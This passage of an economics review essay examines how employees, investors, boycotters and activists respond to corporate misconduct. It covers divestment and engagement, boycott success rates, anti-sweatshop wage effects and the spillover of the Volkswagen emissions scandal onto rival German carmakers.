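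*The Unequal Career Consequences of Misconduct Disclosure*, a 2026 conference paper on Brazil's anti-corruption crackdown, provides a counterexample. Senior white-collar workers at exposed firms took significant pay cuts and were more likely to leave formal employment, while blue-collar workers who stayed in formal jobs or returned to them had large and lasting gains. The paper attributes this to exposure breaking up unfair pay structures. But the gains exclude workers who never returned to a formal job, so they don't show that blue-collar workers as a whole were better off.

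Choi and Gipper cite work by Karpoff and colleagues in which 93% of the executives whom the authorities identified as responsible lost their jobs, and some went to prison. Employees' reactions are a much less precise sanction. A junior colleague's lost bonus deters managers from misconduct only if they care about that colleague or expect the damage to harm them through the firm's results.

### Critics who stay and critics who leave

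Employees are often well placed to object to misconduct. Campbell and Shang argue in *Tone at the Bottom* that many staff are likely to know about it, and they use the text of Glassdoor reviews to measure how likely a firm is to offend. Choi told Walsh that most employees at fraudulent firms don't know the risks until the day they lose their jobs. Both may be right, since a few people in finance can falsify accounts, but mis-selling to thousands of customers takes a large sales force.

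Boards seem to pay attention to employee discontent. *Do Boards Reward and Punish CEOs Based on Employee Satisfaction Ratings* (2024) reports that chief executives tended to get larger bonuses when Glassdoor ratings rose, and that boards dismissed them more often when employees became less satisfied. In Gadgil and Sockin's 2019 draft, ratings fell by 0.145 stars out of five in the three months after a scandal, so a scandal could quickly put pressure on the chief executive. But ratings also depend on pay and working hours, so a chief executive could improve them without addressing the misconduct.

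When employees resign over a scandal, they may weaken the pressure on managers from inside the firm. The employees who mind misconduct most have the strongest reason to leave, but they are also the most likely to object if they stay. The economist Albert Hirschman made this argument about organisations in general in 1970. If it holds after scandals, mass resignations punish the firm but leave the managers who caused the scandal with less opposition from staff.

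The evidence that misconduct gets worse after critics leave a firm is indirect, because the turnover studies don't track firms' later violations. Pierce and Snyder, in *Unethical Demand and Employee Turnover*, argue that where customers want fraud, employees willing to supply it stay longer. The fraudulent firms that Choi and Gipper studied replaced experienced staff with newcomers, who would have found it harder to notice that something had changed. Neither finding shows that critics left in protest or that their departure made misconduct worse.

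The number of extra leavers also limits the effect. Suppose 500 of the company's 10,000 employees would speak up against misconduct. Even if all 59 extra leavers came from this group, 88% of it would remain. The danger is greater when these employees work in one small team, such as the product safety team, because a few resignations could empty it.

The threat that employees will leave may deter misconduct more than their actual departures do. Choi and Gipper cite research by Hass and colleagues in which firms manipulated their earnings less, and had to correct their accounts less often, in industries where workers changed jobs easily. Managers in those industries may behave better because they know their staff could easily leave. However, industries differ in many other ways, so job mobility may not be the cause.

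A threat to resign is credible when workers have scarce skills and another employer nearby wants them. This is consistent with the findings that people with advanced degrees react more strongly and that workers at fraud firms lose heavily in places with few similar employers. Low-paid workers in a one-company town can put little pressure on their employer by resigning.

Employees who stay need to be able to speak safely. Firms can use money as well as threats to discourage them. Choi and Gipper cite evidence that companies granted more stock options to ordinary employees while committing accounting fraud, which gave staff a reason to keep quiet. Legal protection appears to help. From 2019, three US states stopped firms from using non-disclosure agreements to silence workers about unlawful conduct, and strengthened protection against retaliation. Sockin and two co-authors found that employers'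 Glassdoor ratings then fell by about 5% on average, while reviews that mentioned problems with harassment rose by 22%. Before these changes, job-seekers in those states had lacked some of the information they needed to avoid bad employers.

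## Investor divestment and shareholder engagement

Shareholders who object to a company's misconduct can sell their shares (divestment) or keep them and press managers to change (engagement), much as employees can resign or stay and push for change. Selling takes nothing from the company, because the money comes from whoever buys the shares, whereas an employee who resigns leaves a job for the company to fill.

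Divestment can therefore affect conduct only indirectly. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) consider two ways it might do so. The new owners could press for better conduct than the old ones did, but this is unlikely if the old owners sold because they cared about the company's conduct. The sale could also make it more expensive for the company to raise money.

### How selling could raise the cost of capital

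When some investors refuse to hold a company's shares, the price has to fall until others are willing to hold more of them. This would happen even if expected profits stayed the same, whereas price falls on news of misconduct partly reflect lost business. Suppose a share pays $8 a year indefinitely. A buyer who pays $100 earns 8%, and a buyer who pays $80 earns 10%. The return investors require is the company's cost of capital. A new factory that would earn 9% is worth building when capital costs 8%, but not when it costs 10%. Divestment could therefore slow a company's growth, and managers might reform to avoid this.

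Berk and van Binsbergen calculate the size of the effect from three quantities. These are the share of investors' wealth that shuns the targeted firms (s), the share of the stock market those firms make up (q), and the correlation between their returns and those of other firms (ρ). Standard portfolio theory combines them with M, the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets. If the targeted shares are about as volatile as the whole market, then

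increase in cost of capital ≈ M × q × s/(1 − s) × (1 − ρ²)

The fraction s/(1 − s) is the ratio of the divestors' wealth to that of the investors who must absorb their shares. The last term measures how poorly other shares substitute for the targeted ones. If the two groups of shares always moved together, the term would be zero, and the remaining investors would swap one for the other without a discount.

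In the United States, according to Berk and van Binsbergen, socially conscious investors hold less than 2% of stock market wealth and target about a quarter of firms. The correlation is very high. With illustrative values of 6% for M and 0.93 for the correlation, the formula gives

6% × 0.25 × 0.0204 × 0.135 = 0.0041%

The formula gives an increase of 0.41 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) in the return investors require, close to Berk and van Binsbergen's own estimate of 0.44. At 0.44, a company raising $1 billion would have to offer investors about $44,000 more a year, which would hardly change its plans. Even if divestors held half of all wealth, the formula gives an increase of only 0.2 percentage points. Berk and van Binsbergen think divestors would need to hold more than 80% to have a significant effect.

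Berk and van Binsbergen studied companies that joined or left the FTSE USA 4 Good index, which the largest social index fund tracks. Joining or leaving had little effect on a company's share price or cost of capital.

The boycott of South Africa under apartheid also had little effect on share prices. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, examined announcements of pressure from legislators and shareholders, and of companies' decisions to leave the country. Neither kind of news noticeably changed the value of banks and companies with South African operations. But those operations were a very small part of their business, so even losing them entirely might not have affected share prices noticeably.

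### Evidence of larger effects

Other researchers find that shunned companies do pay more for capital. *Social Screens and Systematic Investor Boycott Risk* (Luo and Balvers, 2017) examines "sin stocks", such as tobacco companies, which have earned unusually high returns. In their model, these returns compensate investors for the risk of boycotts by other investors, and the premium remains after accounting for litigation risk and for shares that are hard to sell. The premium also affects companies that nobody is boycotting, so a targeted company may save less by reforming than the size of the premium suggests.

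Hartzmark and Shue (2024), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, list nine more studies suggesting that investors worried about the climate have already changed firms' financing costs, but they call the question contentious. The studies may disagree partly because they cover different markets. A review cited by Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022), in *Exit versus Voice*, found that divestment has little or no lasting effect on the prices of publicly traded shares, but that divestment from other types of asset can affect valuations and the cost of capital. A large listed company has many potential shareholders, while a borrower that relies on a few banks may struggle to replace one. Berk and van Binsbergen's tiny estimate is therefore most convincing for broad divestment from listed companies.

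### When costlier capital makes conduct worse

Even if divestment raises the cost of capital, companies may respond by behaving worse. Clean production often requires spending now to save later, and Hartzmark and Shue point out that a higher cost of capital makes those later savings less attractive. They value a project as C/(r − g), where C is next year's cash flow, r is the cost of capital and g is the cash flow's growth rate.

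Suppose a cement maker can keep an old kiln that earns $10 million every year, or switch to a cleaner one that earns $6 million next year and 4% more each year after that. If capital costs 10%, each option is worth $100 million. At 12%, the old kiln is worth $83 million and the cleaner one $75 million, so the company keeps the old kiln.

Hartzmark and Shue tested this with data on American companies' greenhouse gas emissions from 2002 to 2020. The fifth of companies with the highest emissions per dollar of revenue emitted 261 times as much per dollar as the lowest fifth. After a year in which its shares returned 10%, a high-emission company typically cut its emissions by about 8 tons per million dollars of revenue. The average low-emission company emits only about 5 tons in total for the same revenue, and its emissions hardly changed after such a year. Because a company's plans to cut emissions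 could raise its share price, Hartzmark and Shue also ran the test using the returns of other companies in its industry and found similar results. The 2026 version of their paper reaches the same conclusion.

According to The Evidence-Based Investor's summary of the research, a one-percentage-point higher cost of capital for a high-emission company is associated with 6.2 more tonnes of emissions per million dollars of sales. Combined with Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate that current divestment raises the cost of capital by 0.44 basis points, this implies that divestment adds about 0.03 tonnes per million dollars of sales. If both estimates are right, divestment on its current scale is too weak to do much harm or good through the cost of capital.

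Hartzmark and Shue estimate how companies respond to changes in financing costs from any cause, and assume that they would respond to divestment in the same way. In theory, divestment could also lead companies to cut emissions to win investors back, but they had little to gain from this because sustainable funds held relatively little of high-emission companies even after large cuts. The study also measures emissions per dollar of revenue, and a company that can't afford to expand may pollute less in total while emitting more per dollar.

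The same reasoning could apply to other misconduct that saves money now but risks a loss later. As in Klein and Leffler's model, a shunned company that discounts the future more heavily would have more reason to cut corners.

### What shareholders can do if they stay

Engagement usually begins with letters and private meetings between investors and managers. If these fail, shareholders can put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. Most such proposals in the United States are advisory, so a board can ignore even a majority vote. Elections of directors are binding, and investors can nominate rival candidates. The investment firm Engine No. 1 won three seats on the board of the oil company Exxon Mobil this way in 2021.

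Funds cast many shareholder votes on behalf of their own investors. An investor who dislikes how a fund votes can move to another, which shrinks the first fund. Broccardo and colleagues point out that selling a company's shares, by contrast, leaves the company with the same assets. They also report that the proportion of environmental and social proposals winning a majority rose from 3% in 2016 to 20% in the first half of 2021. More recently, according to Corporate Knights' *Shareholder activists are changing tactics for promoting sustainability*, activists have put more emphasis on private talks, amid attacks on investor rights by the Trump administration.

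Investors' private talks with companies seldom leave a public record, but one large investor gave researchers access to its records. In *Active Ownership*, Karakaş (2015) summarises his study with Elroy Dimson and Xi Li of 2,152 attempts to influence 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. Companies made the requested changes in 18% of cases, after an average of nearly a year and a half. The success rate was 24% for requests about corporate governance and 13% for environmental and social requests. Companies were more likely to make the changes when they had reason to worry about their reputation and when the investor worked with others.

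In the year after a successful shareholder engagement began, the company's shares outperformed those of similar-sized companies by 7.1%. Unsuccessful engagements had no measurable effect on the share price. Companies that agreed to shareholders' requests may have been about to improve anyway, so engagement may not have caused all of the gain. The gain also suggests that many of the requests were good for profits, so persuading managers to give up profitable misconduct is likely to be harder.

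### An experiment with index membership

A randomised experiment avoids the problem that companies choose whether to cooperate. *The Impact of Climate Engagement* (Heeb and Kölbel, 2025) describes one conducted with a provider of climate indices, whose rules reduced a company's weight if it lacked an independently verified climate target. The provider wrote to 300 of 1,227 companies, chosen at random, and encouraged them to commit to such a target to stay in the indices. After a year, 21.0% of these companies had made the commitment, compared with 15.7% of the others, a difference equivalent to about 16 of the 300 companies.

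The threat of exit probably did not work through the share price. Exchange-traded funds tracking the indices held only about $100 million, or about $80,000 for each of the 1,227 companies if spread evenly. Institutional investors with more than $1 trillion in total assets also licensed the indices, but that figure includes money that did not follow them. Managers may have cared more about losing their place in a climate index than about the money. If the rule also applied to companies that received no letter, the experiment measured the effect of drawing attention to the threat rather than the effect of the threat itself.

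Heeb, Kölbel and Weder (2024), in *Engagement Experiment*, registered a plan for a minority shareholder to ask 28 of 56 large companies to set up a board committee on environmental, social and governance issues. With 56 companies, the experiment could detect only a large effect. A similar experiment could help separate the effect of a request from the effect of a threat to sell.

Commitments and committees are also easier to obtain than lower emissions. In *Can Investor Coalitions Drive Corporate Climate Action?*, Hastreiter (2025) used difference-in-differences comparisons to study Climate Action 100+, the world's largest climate-focused investor coalition. He found no evidence that it had improved companies' climate disclosures or reduced their emissions. The asset manager Mirova describes research on shareholders' climate proposals which found that, two years after a proposal, targeted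 companies' environmental ratings were nearly 20% higher but their emissions had barely changed.

Broccardo and colleagues cite a more encouraging study by Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, which used data from individual plants. It found that companies cut their toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions after they received proposals from environmental investors. Engagement can therefore change what a company does, but given these conflicting results, a new target or a better rating is poor evidence that its conduct has changed.

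### Exit against voice

Broccardo and colleagues compare divestment and engagement in a model where each firm can pay to stop polluting and investors give some weight to other people's welfare. An investor with a weight of 0.01 would give up $1 to bring others more than $100.

They illustrate the model with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have incinerated a toxic chemical instead of releasing it into the Ohio River. Incineration would have cost $19 million and prevented an estimated $350 million of harm, but DuPont decided against it. Someone with $500,000 spread across today's American stock market owns about one hundred-millionth of each company, so that person's share of the cost would be 19 cents. If shareholders had been able to vote on the decision, anyone who cared even slightly about others would have voted for incineration.

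A shareholder with 20% of DuPont, as one family had at the time, would lose $3.8 million from incineration and would vote for it only if they gave harm to outsiders a weight above about 0.011. The calculation is hypothetical, and Broccardo and colleagues have no evidence that the family took part in the decision. But it shows why large shareholders, whom economists usually expect to keep managers in check, may have more reason than small ones to tolerate harm to outsiders.

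Divestment requires much more concern for others than voting does. If a tenth of investors sell, a polluting firm's value falls by only a tenth of the cost of cleaning up, because other investors buy the cheaper shares. Divestors also give up the higher returns on those shares. If every firm faced DuPont's costs, nobody who put a weight below about 0.04 on others' welfare would divest. Voting avoids this problem because all shareholders share the cost of the majority's decision, including those who voted against it.

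This result depends on most investors caring at least a little about others. If most are entirely selfish, they vote against cleaning up, and divestment by the minority may achieve more than voting. The model also assumes that the vote is binding and that everyone knows the harm and the cost of preventing it. The model therefore fits a known source of pollution better than a hidden fraud, since shareholders can't vote to stop something they don't know about. Exposure makes the misconduct known, but managers may still know far more than shareholders about what it would take to prevent a repeat.

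Some of the model's assumptions favour divestment. It assumes that investors publicly commit to avoiding polluting firms and keep their word. In practice, once some firms have cleaned up, divestors would be tempted to buy shares in the remaining polluters, which earn more. Managers who expect this have less reason to reform.

Takeovers can also undo reforms won through shareholder votes. A bidder can buy a reformed company, return it to its more profitable old methods and keep the gain. American companies' legal defences against unwanted bids make this less likely.

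### Stigma and politics

Supporters of divestment can reply that selling shares matters as a public accusation, whatever its effect on the share price. Broccardo and colleagues accept part of this argument. A corporate vote makes the news perhaps twice, at its announcement and its result, while a divestment campaign can make the news each time a famous institution joins. The campaign can also change people's views and put pressure on investors who don't care about the issue.

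Ewers, Donges and colleagues (2019), in *Divestment may burst the carbon bubble*, model how divestment could affect markets. Some investors sell fossil fuel assets on moral grounds and others because they fear losses from climate policy, and each group's sales can encourage the other's. Divestment then has a large effect if investors come to expect strong climate policy. The result therefore depends on the prospect of new laws, which a campaign against one company's misconduct may not create.

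If stigma threatens a company with costly laws or lost customers, its share price should fall as the campaign gains support. The South African study found little sign of this, although the companies' small operations there make it a weak test. The study also doesn't show whether the boycott put political pressure on the South African government, because such pressure might not have affected the value of foreign companies. The index experiment offers some support for the stigma explanation, because companies responded to a threat that involved little money, although they offered only a commitment.

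### Founders and private owners

Founders can protect themselves from other shareholders by creating two classes of shares. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company in shares with ten votes each, while all other shares have one vote. The founder then has 100 votes for every 90 held by everyone else, and can defeat a reform that every other shareholder supports. Broccardo and colleagues note that founders who expect pressure from shareholders may write such rules into the company's charter before they sell shares to the public.

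A founder with this much control may still choose reform. In the DuPont example, someone with 10% of the shares would bear $1.9 million of the cost and would support incineration with a weight of about 0.006 or more. But the decision depends on one person's values. Divestment can reduce the founder's wealth by lowering the share price, but it can't force the founder out or lead to a hostile takeover. The founder may not need new investors if the company can fund its growth from profits.

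Most outsiders hold no shares in a privately owned company, so they cannot sell or vote. Only its owners, lenders and prospective investors have any financial leverage. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that refusing to fund a profitable project rarely stops it, because other investors will fund it instead. A refusal is more likely to matter if the company needs more money than the remaining investors can supply. Those who do invest can bargain for board seats or the right to veto certain decisions, but they must do so before they hand over the money.

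## Boycotts and activist campaigns

Activists do not need to own shares in a company to campaign against it, so they can put pressure even on a founder who holds most of the votes. In a boycott, they ask customers to stop buying until the company changes a practice. On Iacobucci's account, boycotts should rarely work, because individual customers have little reason to make the sacrifice. Most campaigns do seem to leave sales unchanged. Companies still promise changes in about a quarter of the boycotts that national newspapers report, probably because they fear damage to their image.

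### From target to pressure

King's *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* covers 133 boycotts that activists launched in the United States against publicly traded companies between 1990 and 2005. Religious complaints were the most common (23%), followed by racial discrimination (13%) and the environment (11%). Some boycotts named several companies, and King had enough data to analyse 177 targets.

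Activists tend to target famous companies. Those near the top of Fortune magazine's ranking of admired companies were especially likely to face a boycott. After the first report of a boycott, they also attracted roughly four times as many further articles as companies outside the ranking. Boycotts led by organisations with thousands of members got more than ten times the further coverage of those led by informal groups, and a celebrity's support also increased coverage. But the average target appeared in only 0.6 further national newspaper articles in the six months after the first report.

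Activists who win media coverage can threaten a company's sales, its image or both. The Earth Island Institute, an environmental group, organised a boycott of Heinz's StarKist tuna. According to *Keeping up Appearances* (McDonnell and King, 2013), the group wanted the public to associate Heinz with killing dolphins, when the company wanted to look caring and health-conscious. The group's director did not claim that Heinz would lose much revenue.

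Some campaigns have reduced companies' sales. *Do Social Movements Improve Corporate Behaviors* (Soule, 2021) reports that sales fell by 4.7% after the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s, and that the clothing maker Fruit of the Loom lost $50 million in sales during a 2009 boycott over a factory closure in Honduras. These cases may be unusual. *NGO Activism* (Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith, 2024) found no meaningful change in American companies' quarterly sales around campaigns against them by non-governmental organisations (NGOs).

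Investors react slightly to boycotts. In King's data, the average target's shares fell by 0.46% relative to the market over the day of the announcement and the day after. Shares in the mining companies that Kreitmeir and colleagues studied fell about four times as much after news reports linked the companies to a killing. In the first two days of a boycott, large companies lost more than small ones, and companies ranked highly by Fortune lost somewhat less. The size of the organisation behind the boycott made no detectable difference over those two days.

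In King's study, each earlier article about a boycott was associated with a share price about 0.7 percentage points lower when the next report appeared. Moving from average earlier coverage to the heaviest in the sample was associated with a decline of 2.77%. When the National Hispanic Media Coalition boycotted Disney in 1997 over its record of hiring Latino executives, all the newspapers in the study covered the boycott. Disney's sales stayed strong, but its shares fell 3.48% below their expected level. The company eventually announced that it would promote eight Latinos to top executive positions.

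It is hard to tell how much of these later falls the coverage caused, because a more serious accusation could both attract more coverage and worry investors more, even if none of them read the articles. King controlled for the subject of the boycott, but not for how damaging the accusation was.

### When companies give way

King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, asked why some boycotted companies concede and others don't. Companies were most likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of coverage, and the coverage had more effect on those whose reputation had recently declined. According to the summary in civilresistance.info's *Brayden King*, falling sales also made companies more vulnerable. A company in trouble may be less confident that it can withstand the bad publicity.

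The later study had similar results. Companies were more likely to concede when a boycott drew more articles, had the support of a public figure or targeted a subsidiary. They were less likely to concede when the organisation behind the boycott was small or the boycott named several companies. A fall in the share price also seemed to matter, but its effect was not statistically significant once King controlled for press coverage. These details need checking because the published fit statistics are far worse than a coin flip would achieve on 177 cases, which must be an error. The link between coverage and concessions is better supported because the 2008 study also found it.

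Estimates of how often boycotts succeed are fairly consistent. McDonnell and Werner (2015), in *Blacklisted Benefactors*, found that 23% of targets conceded, and they cite earlier figures of 26% and 28%. All these rates are probably too high, because the researchers found their cases in national newspapers. McDonnell and King think that companies likely responded to none of the boycotts that newspapers missed. Suppose activists launch 400 boycotts, newspapers report 100 of them, and 25 of those win a concession. If the other 300 achieve nothing, the true success rate is about 6%, not 25%. A concession can also be the reason newspapers report a boycott.

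King defends using only boycotts reported in newspapers, arguing that a boycott nobody hears about can't put much pressure on anyone. That is reasonable for a study of how publicity works, and King argues that leaving out unreported boycotts makes the estimated effect of coverage too small, if anything. But leaving them out can still inflate the success rate, which activists might use to decide whether a boycott is worth organising. Some companies may also give in to a private threat before anyone announces a boycott, and omitting these successes would bias the rate downward.

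### Advertising good deeds

A company that doesn't want to concede can argue back, change the subject or wait for the press to lose interest. In 1990, after a Christian group accused it of sponsoring indecent television, Burger King argued back with newspaper advertisements declaring its support for traditional American values. Waiting can work too. A group for parents of murdered children boycotted the fashion company Benetton in 2000 over advertisements featuring death row inmates, but the group couldn't keep the story in the news, and King reports that the brand was virtually unharmed.

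McDonnell and King examined how boycotted companies try to shift attention to their good deeds. They counted press releases about activities such as disaster relief or support for schools in the six months before and after 221 companies became boycott targets. They paired each target with a company of similar size and reputation that had issued a similar number of such releases. The boycotted companies' average rose from 2.42 releases to 3.37. The study's figures imply that the comparison companies' average fell from 2.61 to about 2.41, so a boycott added a little over one press release per company.

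None of the press releases that companies issued about their good deeds after a boycott mentioned the boycott. McDonnell and King interpret this as an attempt to dilute the bad news without repeating the accusation. Each additional newspaper article about the boycott raised the rate of these releases by 12%, which is consistent with managers responding to the publicity.

The releases were not longer than those issued before the boycott, nor were they more likely to involve a donation or a larger sum. Companies also tended to repeat their past practice. Among companies outside the Fortune ranking, the chance of issuing at least four such releases after the boycott was less than 1% for a company that had issued none before it and nearly 70% for one that had issued ten. Admired companies with a long record of publicizing good deeds responded less than others with a similar record, perhaps because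 they felt their reputation was already safe.

Someone who read only these press releases would see a company doing more good than before, but would not learn whether it had changed the practice that prompted the boycott. The company could also have fixed the problem, so the releases are not proof that it ignored the complaint.

### Politicians keep their distance

A boycott can make a company's support embarrassing for politicians, who have their own reputations to protect. McDonnell and Werner tested this using campaign contributions from corporate political action committees, the funds through which a company's managers and shareholders give money to candidates. They compared 203 boycotted companies with 203 others of similar size and standing in the same industries.

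After a boycott, the share of the company's contributions that politicians returned rose by 1.6 percentage points, to roughly double its usual level, though they still kept the great majority of the money. The increase was about 3.4 points for boycotts covered in more than one newspaper article, and McDonnell and Werner could detect no increase for the rest. The companies' committees also gave slightly less, perhaps to avoid a public rejection.

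A returned contribution costs a company little, since it gets the money back. Losing government contracts is more expensive. In the published version of the study, McDonnell and Werner report that boycotted companies received fewer of these contracts and fewer invitations to testify before Congress. A lost contract is a reputational loss in the strict sense, because the government is a customer.

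Politicians may have been reacting to the underlying scandal rather than the boycott. In *Business, Boycotts, and Backroom Politics*, Brooks gives the example of politicians who stopped cashing BP's cheques after an oil rig caught fire and the company faced boycotts. Comparing BP with companies that had neither a fire nor a boycott can't separate the effects of the two.

Companies that publicised good deeds after a boycott had no detectable rise in refunds from politicians, whereas those that publicised none had a rise of about 2.1 points. Refunds rose more at companies that gave in to the boycott, although this result fell just short of statistical significance. McDonnell and Werner suggest that a concession confirms the accusation, but the companies that conceded may also have been those facing the most damaging campaigns. If politicians do respond this way, they give companies a reason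 to spend on publicity before reform.

### Timing a campaign around the annual meeting

Activists can also work through shareholders. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Fioretti and colleagues examine 2,512 campaigns that 731 NGOs launched against 523 American companies between 2010 and 2021. NGOs were five to six times more likely to launch a campaign in the week of a company's annual meeting than in other weeks. Press coverage of companies peaks that week, but by then most shareholders have voted. At Microsoft's 2023 meeting, for example, investors had cast more than 85% of the eligible votes in advance.

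Meeting-day campaigns mainly brought publicity, and mostly to new NGOs. A meeting-day launch increased negative news about the target when the campaign was one of the NGO's first three. Among American NGOs with financial records, those founded after 2000 also received more donations. Established groups gained little extra publicity, but their meeting-day campaigns raised the chance of a shareholder proposal on the same issue a year later by about two percentage points.

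Campaigns launched before the shareholder meeting had more influence on that year's proposals. Fioretti and colleagues count a proposal as successful if it wins a majority or if its sponsor withdraws it before the vote, typically after a commitment from the company. About a third of environmental and social proposals succeeded by this definition. A campaign launched one month before the meeting raised the chance of success by three percentage points, and one launched six months before raised it by two, compared with a campaign launched seven to eleven months before.

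Early and late campaigns probably worked differently. Campaigns launched one or three months before the vote raised shareholders' support by nearly two percentage points, from an average of 24%. Those launched six months before did not change the vote, so their effect seems to have come from companies settling with the sponsors. Because most shareholder votes are advisory, a settlement may achieve more than a slightly larger minority vote.

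Fioretti and colleagues explain the timing with a model in which an NGO needs public awareness of its issue and a reputation for being able to sustain pressure. Awareness changes from one campaign to the next according to

new awareness = ρ × old awareness + (1 − ρ) × visibility of the campaign

where ρ is the proportion of existing awareness that carries over. A meeting-day campaign has a visibility of 1. If ρ is 0.5, a group that starts from nothing reaches 0.5 after its first meeting-day campaign, 0.75 after its second and 0.875 after its third. A fourth adds only about 0.06. By then the group has more to gain from campaigning earlier, provided shareholders believe it can rally support. If an early campaign succeeds, they take the group more seriously next time. If it fails, they take it less seriously. The data fit this account, since NGOs tend to launch their first campaigns at the meeting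 and later ones progressively further ahead.

Companies' conduct scores, which are ratings of environmental and social performance by the financial data firm MSCI, followed a similar pattern. After experienced groups launched campaigns three to six months before a meeting, the target's score rose by about 2% over the next year. Meeting-day campaigns had no detectable effect. Early campaigns by inexperienced groups brought no improvement and may have preceded lower scores.

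A 2% rise in a rating is weak evidence of better conduct, because ratings can improve while emissions barely change, as in the research on climate proposals that Mirova described. Experienced groups may also know which companies are about to give way and time their campaigns accordingly.

To deal with this second problem, Fioretti and colleagues used an index of fashion brands that the campaign group Fashion Revolution published each April from 2016 to 2019. The group chose the date to mark the 2013 collapse of the Rana Plaza garment factory, so it was unrelated to the timing of companies' annual meetings. Some companies met soon after publication and others had already met. Shareholder proposals on the index's issues were seven percentage points more likely to succeed if the index came out before the meeting, and received about eight percentage points more support.

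The direction matches the main results, but the test covers only 40 proposals at 23 companies. If half of them came before publication and half after, a seven-point gap is only one or two proposals. Companies whose meetings fell two months after publication also improved their index scores by about ten points over the following year. Because the index scores brands on both disclosure and conduct, a company could earn some of those points by publishing more about its factories without changing them.

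### Promises and wages

The research on boycotts has the same weakness. King counted a concession when a company publicly acknowledged the boycotters' concerns and promised to meet their demands within the six months under study. McDonnell and Werner likewise relied on public statements reported in newspapers. Neither study checked whether the companies did what they promised. Their success rates therefore include any cases of decoupling, where a company adopts a policy but doesn't follow it. They also miss companies that changed quietly to avoid encouraging other activists.

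Some corporate concessions are easier to verify than others. In 2001, Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that showed a Black man with a gold Toyota emblem on his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement, which the public could easily confirm. It also announced plans to increase its spending on minority businesses by 35%, but outsiders would need several years of purchasing records to verify that. Soule distinguishes concrete concessions from symbolic ones, but outsiders often can't tell from the announcement alone which kind a company has made.

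The anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s allow a better test because researchers could look at workers' wages. Activists accused Nike, Reebok, Adidas and other brands of selling goods from factories with very low pay, many of them in Indonesia. In *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, Harrison and Scorse compared wage growth at foreign-owned and exporting firms in the targeted regions or industries before and after the campaigns began. They found that the campaigns led to large increases in inflation-adjusted wages.

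The Indonesian government was raising the minimum wage during the same period, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited activists with wage increases caused by the law. Harrison and Scorse could compare the effects of the law and the campaigns because the minimum wage applied to all regions and firms, while the campaigns concentrated on certain districts. In an earlier version, *Moving Up or Moving Out*, Harrison and Scorse (2004) estimated that the two together raised unskilled workers' real wages at targeted plants by 50%, with the campaigns causing only part of that increase.

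Harrison and Scorse found that the higher minimum wage reduced employment among unskilled workers, but they found no such reduction from the campaigns, which also raised pay. Targeted plants were more likely to close, but the surviving plants hired enough workers to offset the losses. The people hired were not necessarily those who had lost their jobs, so some workers could have suffered even though total employment did not fall. Harrison and Scorse also think the campaigns probably encouraged some plants to leave Indonesia, and the wage data can't show how those plants treated workers in the countries they moved to.

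## Effects on other firms in the same industry

Activists singled out Nike over its factories even though its suppliers' working conditions were no worse than those of its competitors, according to Barnett and King (2008) in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*. The campaign could have helped competitors if Nike's customers switched to them, or hurt them if shoppers decided that all sports shoes came from sweatshops. Researchers call the first effect substitution and the second contagion.

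A scandal can send customers to a rival and also drive away some of the rival's own. Suppose it costs a firm 100 customers, and 40 of them go to a rival that already has 1,000. If the scandal also puts off 5% of the rival's existing customers, the rival loses 50 and ends up with 10 fewer than before. Sales and share prices show only this net result, so a rival whose sales barely change may still have gained and lost many customers.

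Barnett and King list several cases in which contagion was stronger. In a study by Jarrell and Peltzman, a drug company's recall lowered the combined value of 50 competitors by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that recalled them.

According to the economist Jean Tirole, contagion occurs when outsiders can't observe what each member of a group does and so judge members partly by the group's record. A newcomer can then suffer for things that happened before it arrived. Governments sometimes treat an industry as a unit for the same reason. The United States charged all chemical producers a fee to clean up toxic waste dumps because it couldn't work out which firms had filled them. A firm may therefore have to pay for a rival's misconduct even if its own customers trust it completely.

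### Volkswagen and the other German carmakers

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing a "defeat device" in its diesel cars, which was software that recognised an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls properly only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the official limits, according to *Sorting on the Used-Car Market After the Volkswagen Emission Scandal* (2019). Some cars needed only new software, while others needed serious engine work. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States.

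Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023), in *Firms and Collective Reputation*, studied how the Volkswagen emissions scandal affected US sales of the other German carmakers' brands (BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart). They used a difference-in-differences comparison with carmakers from other countries. They also estimated a model of demand, using prices, features and sales to infer how much buyers value each car and which cars they see as alternatives.

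The scandal lowered the value that buyers placed on the other German companies' cars by an average of $2,057 and cut those companies' annual sales by 34.6%. The 34.6% drop is relative to what the companies would have sold without the scandal, so it may differ from the year-to-year change in their actual sales.

An earlier version of the paper by Bachmann and colleagues put the loss at about 105,000 vehicles worth $5.2 billion, or roughly $49,500 each. $2,057 is only about 4% of that price. A change that small can remove a third of sales only if a great many buyers were nearly indifferent between a German car and another make. The size of the estimate therefore depends heavily on the model's assumption about how readily people switch, and is much less certain than its direction.

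The most obvious alternative explanation is that Americans turned away from diesel cars, which BMW and Mercedes-Benz also sold. That would have reduced their sales without anyone trusting the companies less. In the earlier version of their paper, Bachmann and colleagues found that the move away from diesel had added to the fall in sales, but in the published version its contribution was negligible. Substitution can't explain the fall either, because some of the customers Volkswagen lost bought other German cars. This raised the rivals' sales, so contagion must have reduced them by more than the net loss. Bachmann and colleagues also found signs of a damaged reputation in internet searches and in the tone of social media posts.

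The comparison would still be misleading if something else, such as an ageing range of models, had hurt only German carmakers in the same months. Contagion also doesn't prove that buyers were being unfair. Those who took Volkswagen's conduct as a sign of how other German carmakers behaved may have been partly right, since in 2020 Daimler, the maker of Mercedes-Benz, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle American allegations that it had also cheated on diesel emissions.

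### When rivals gain

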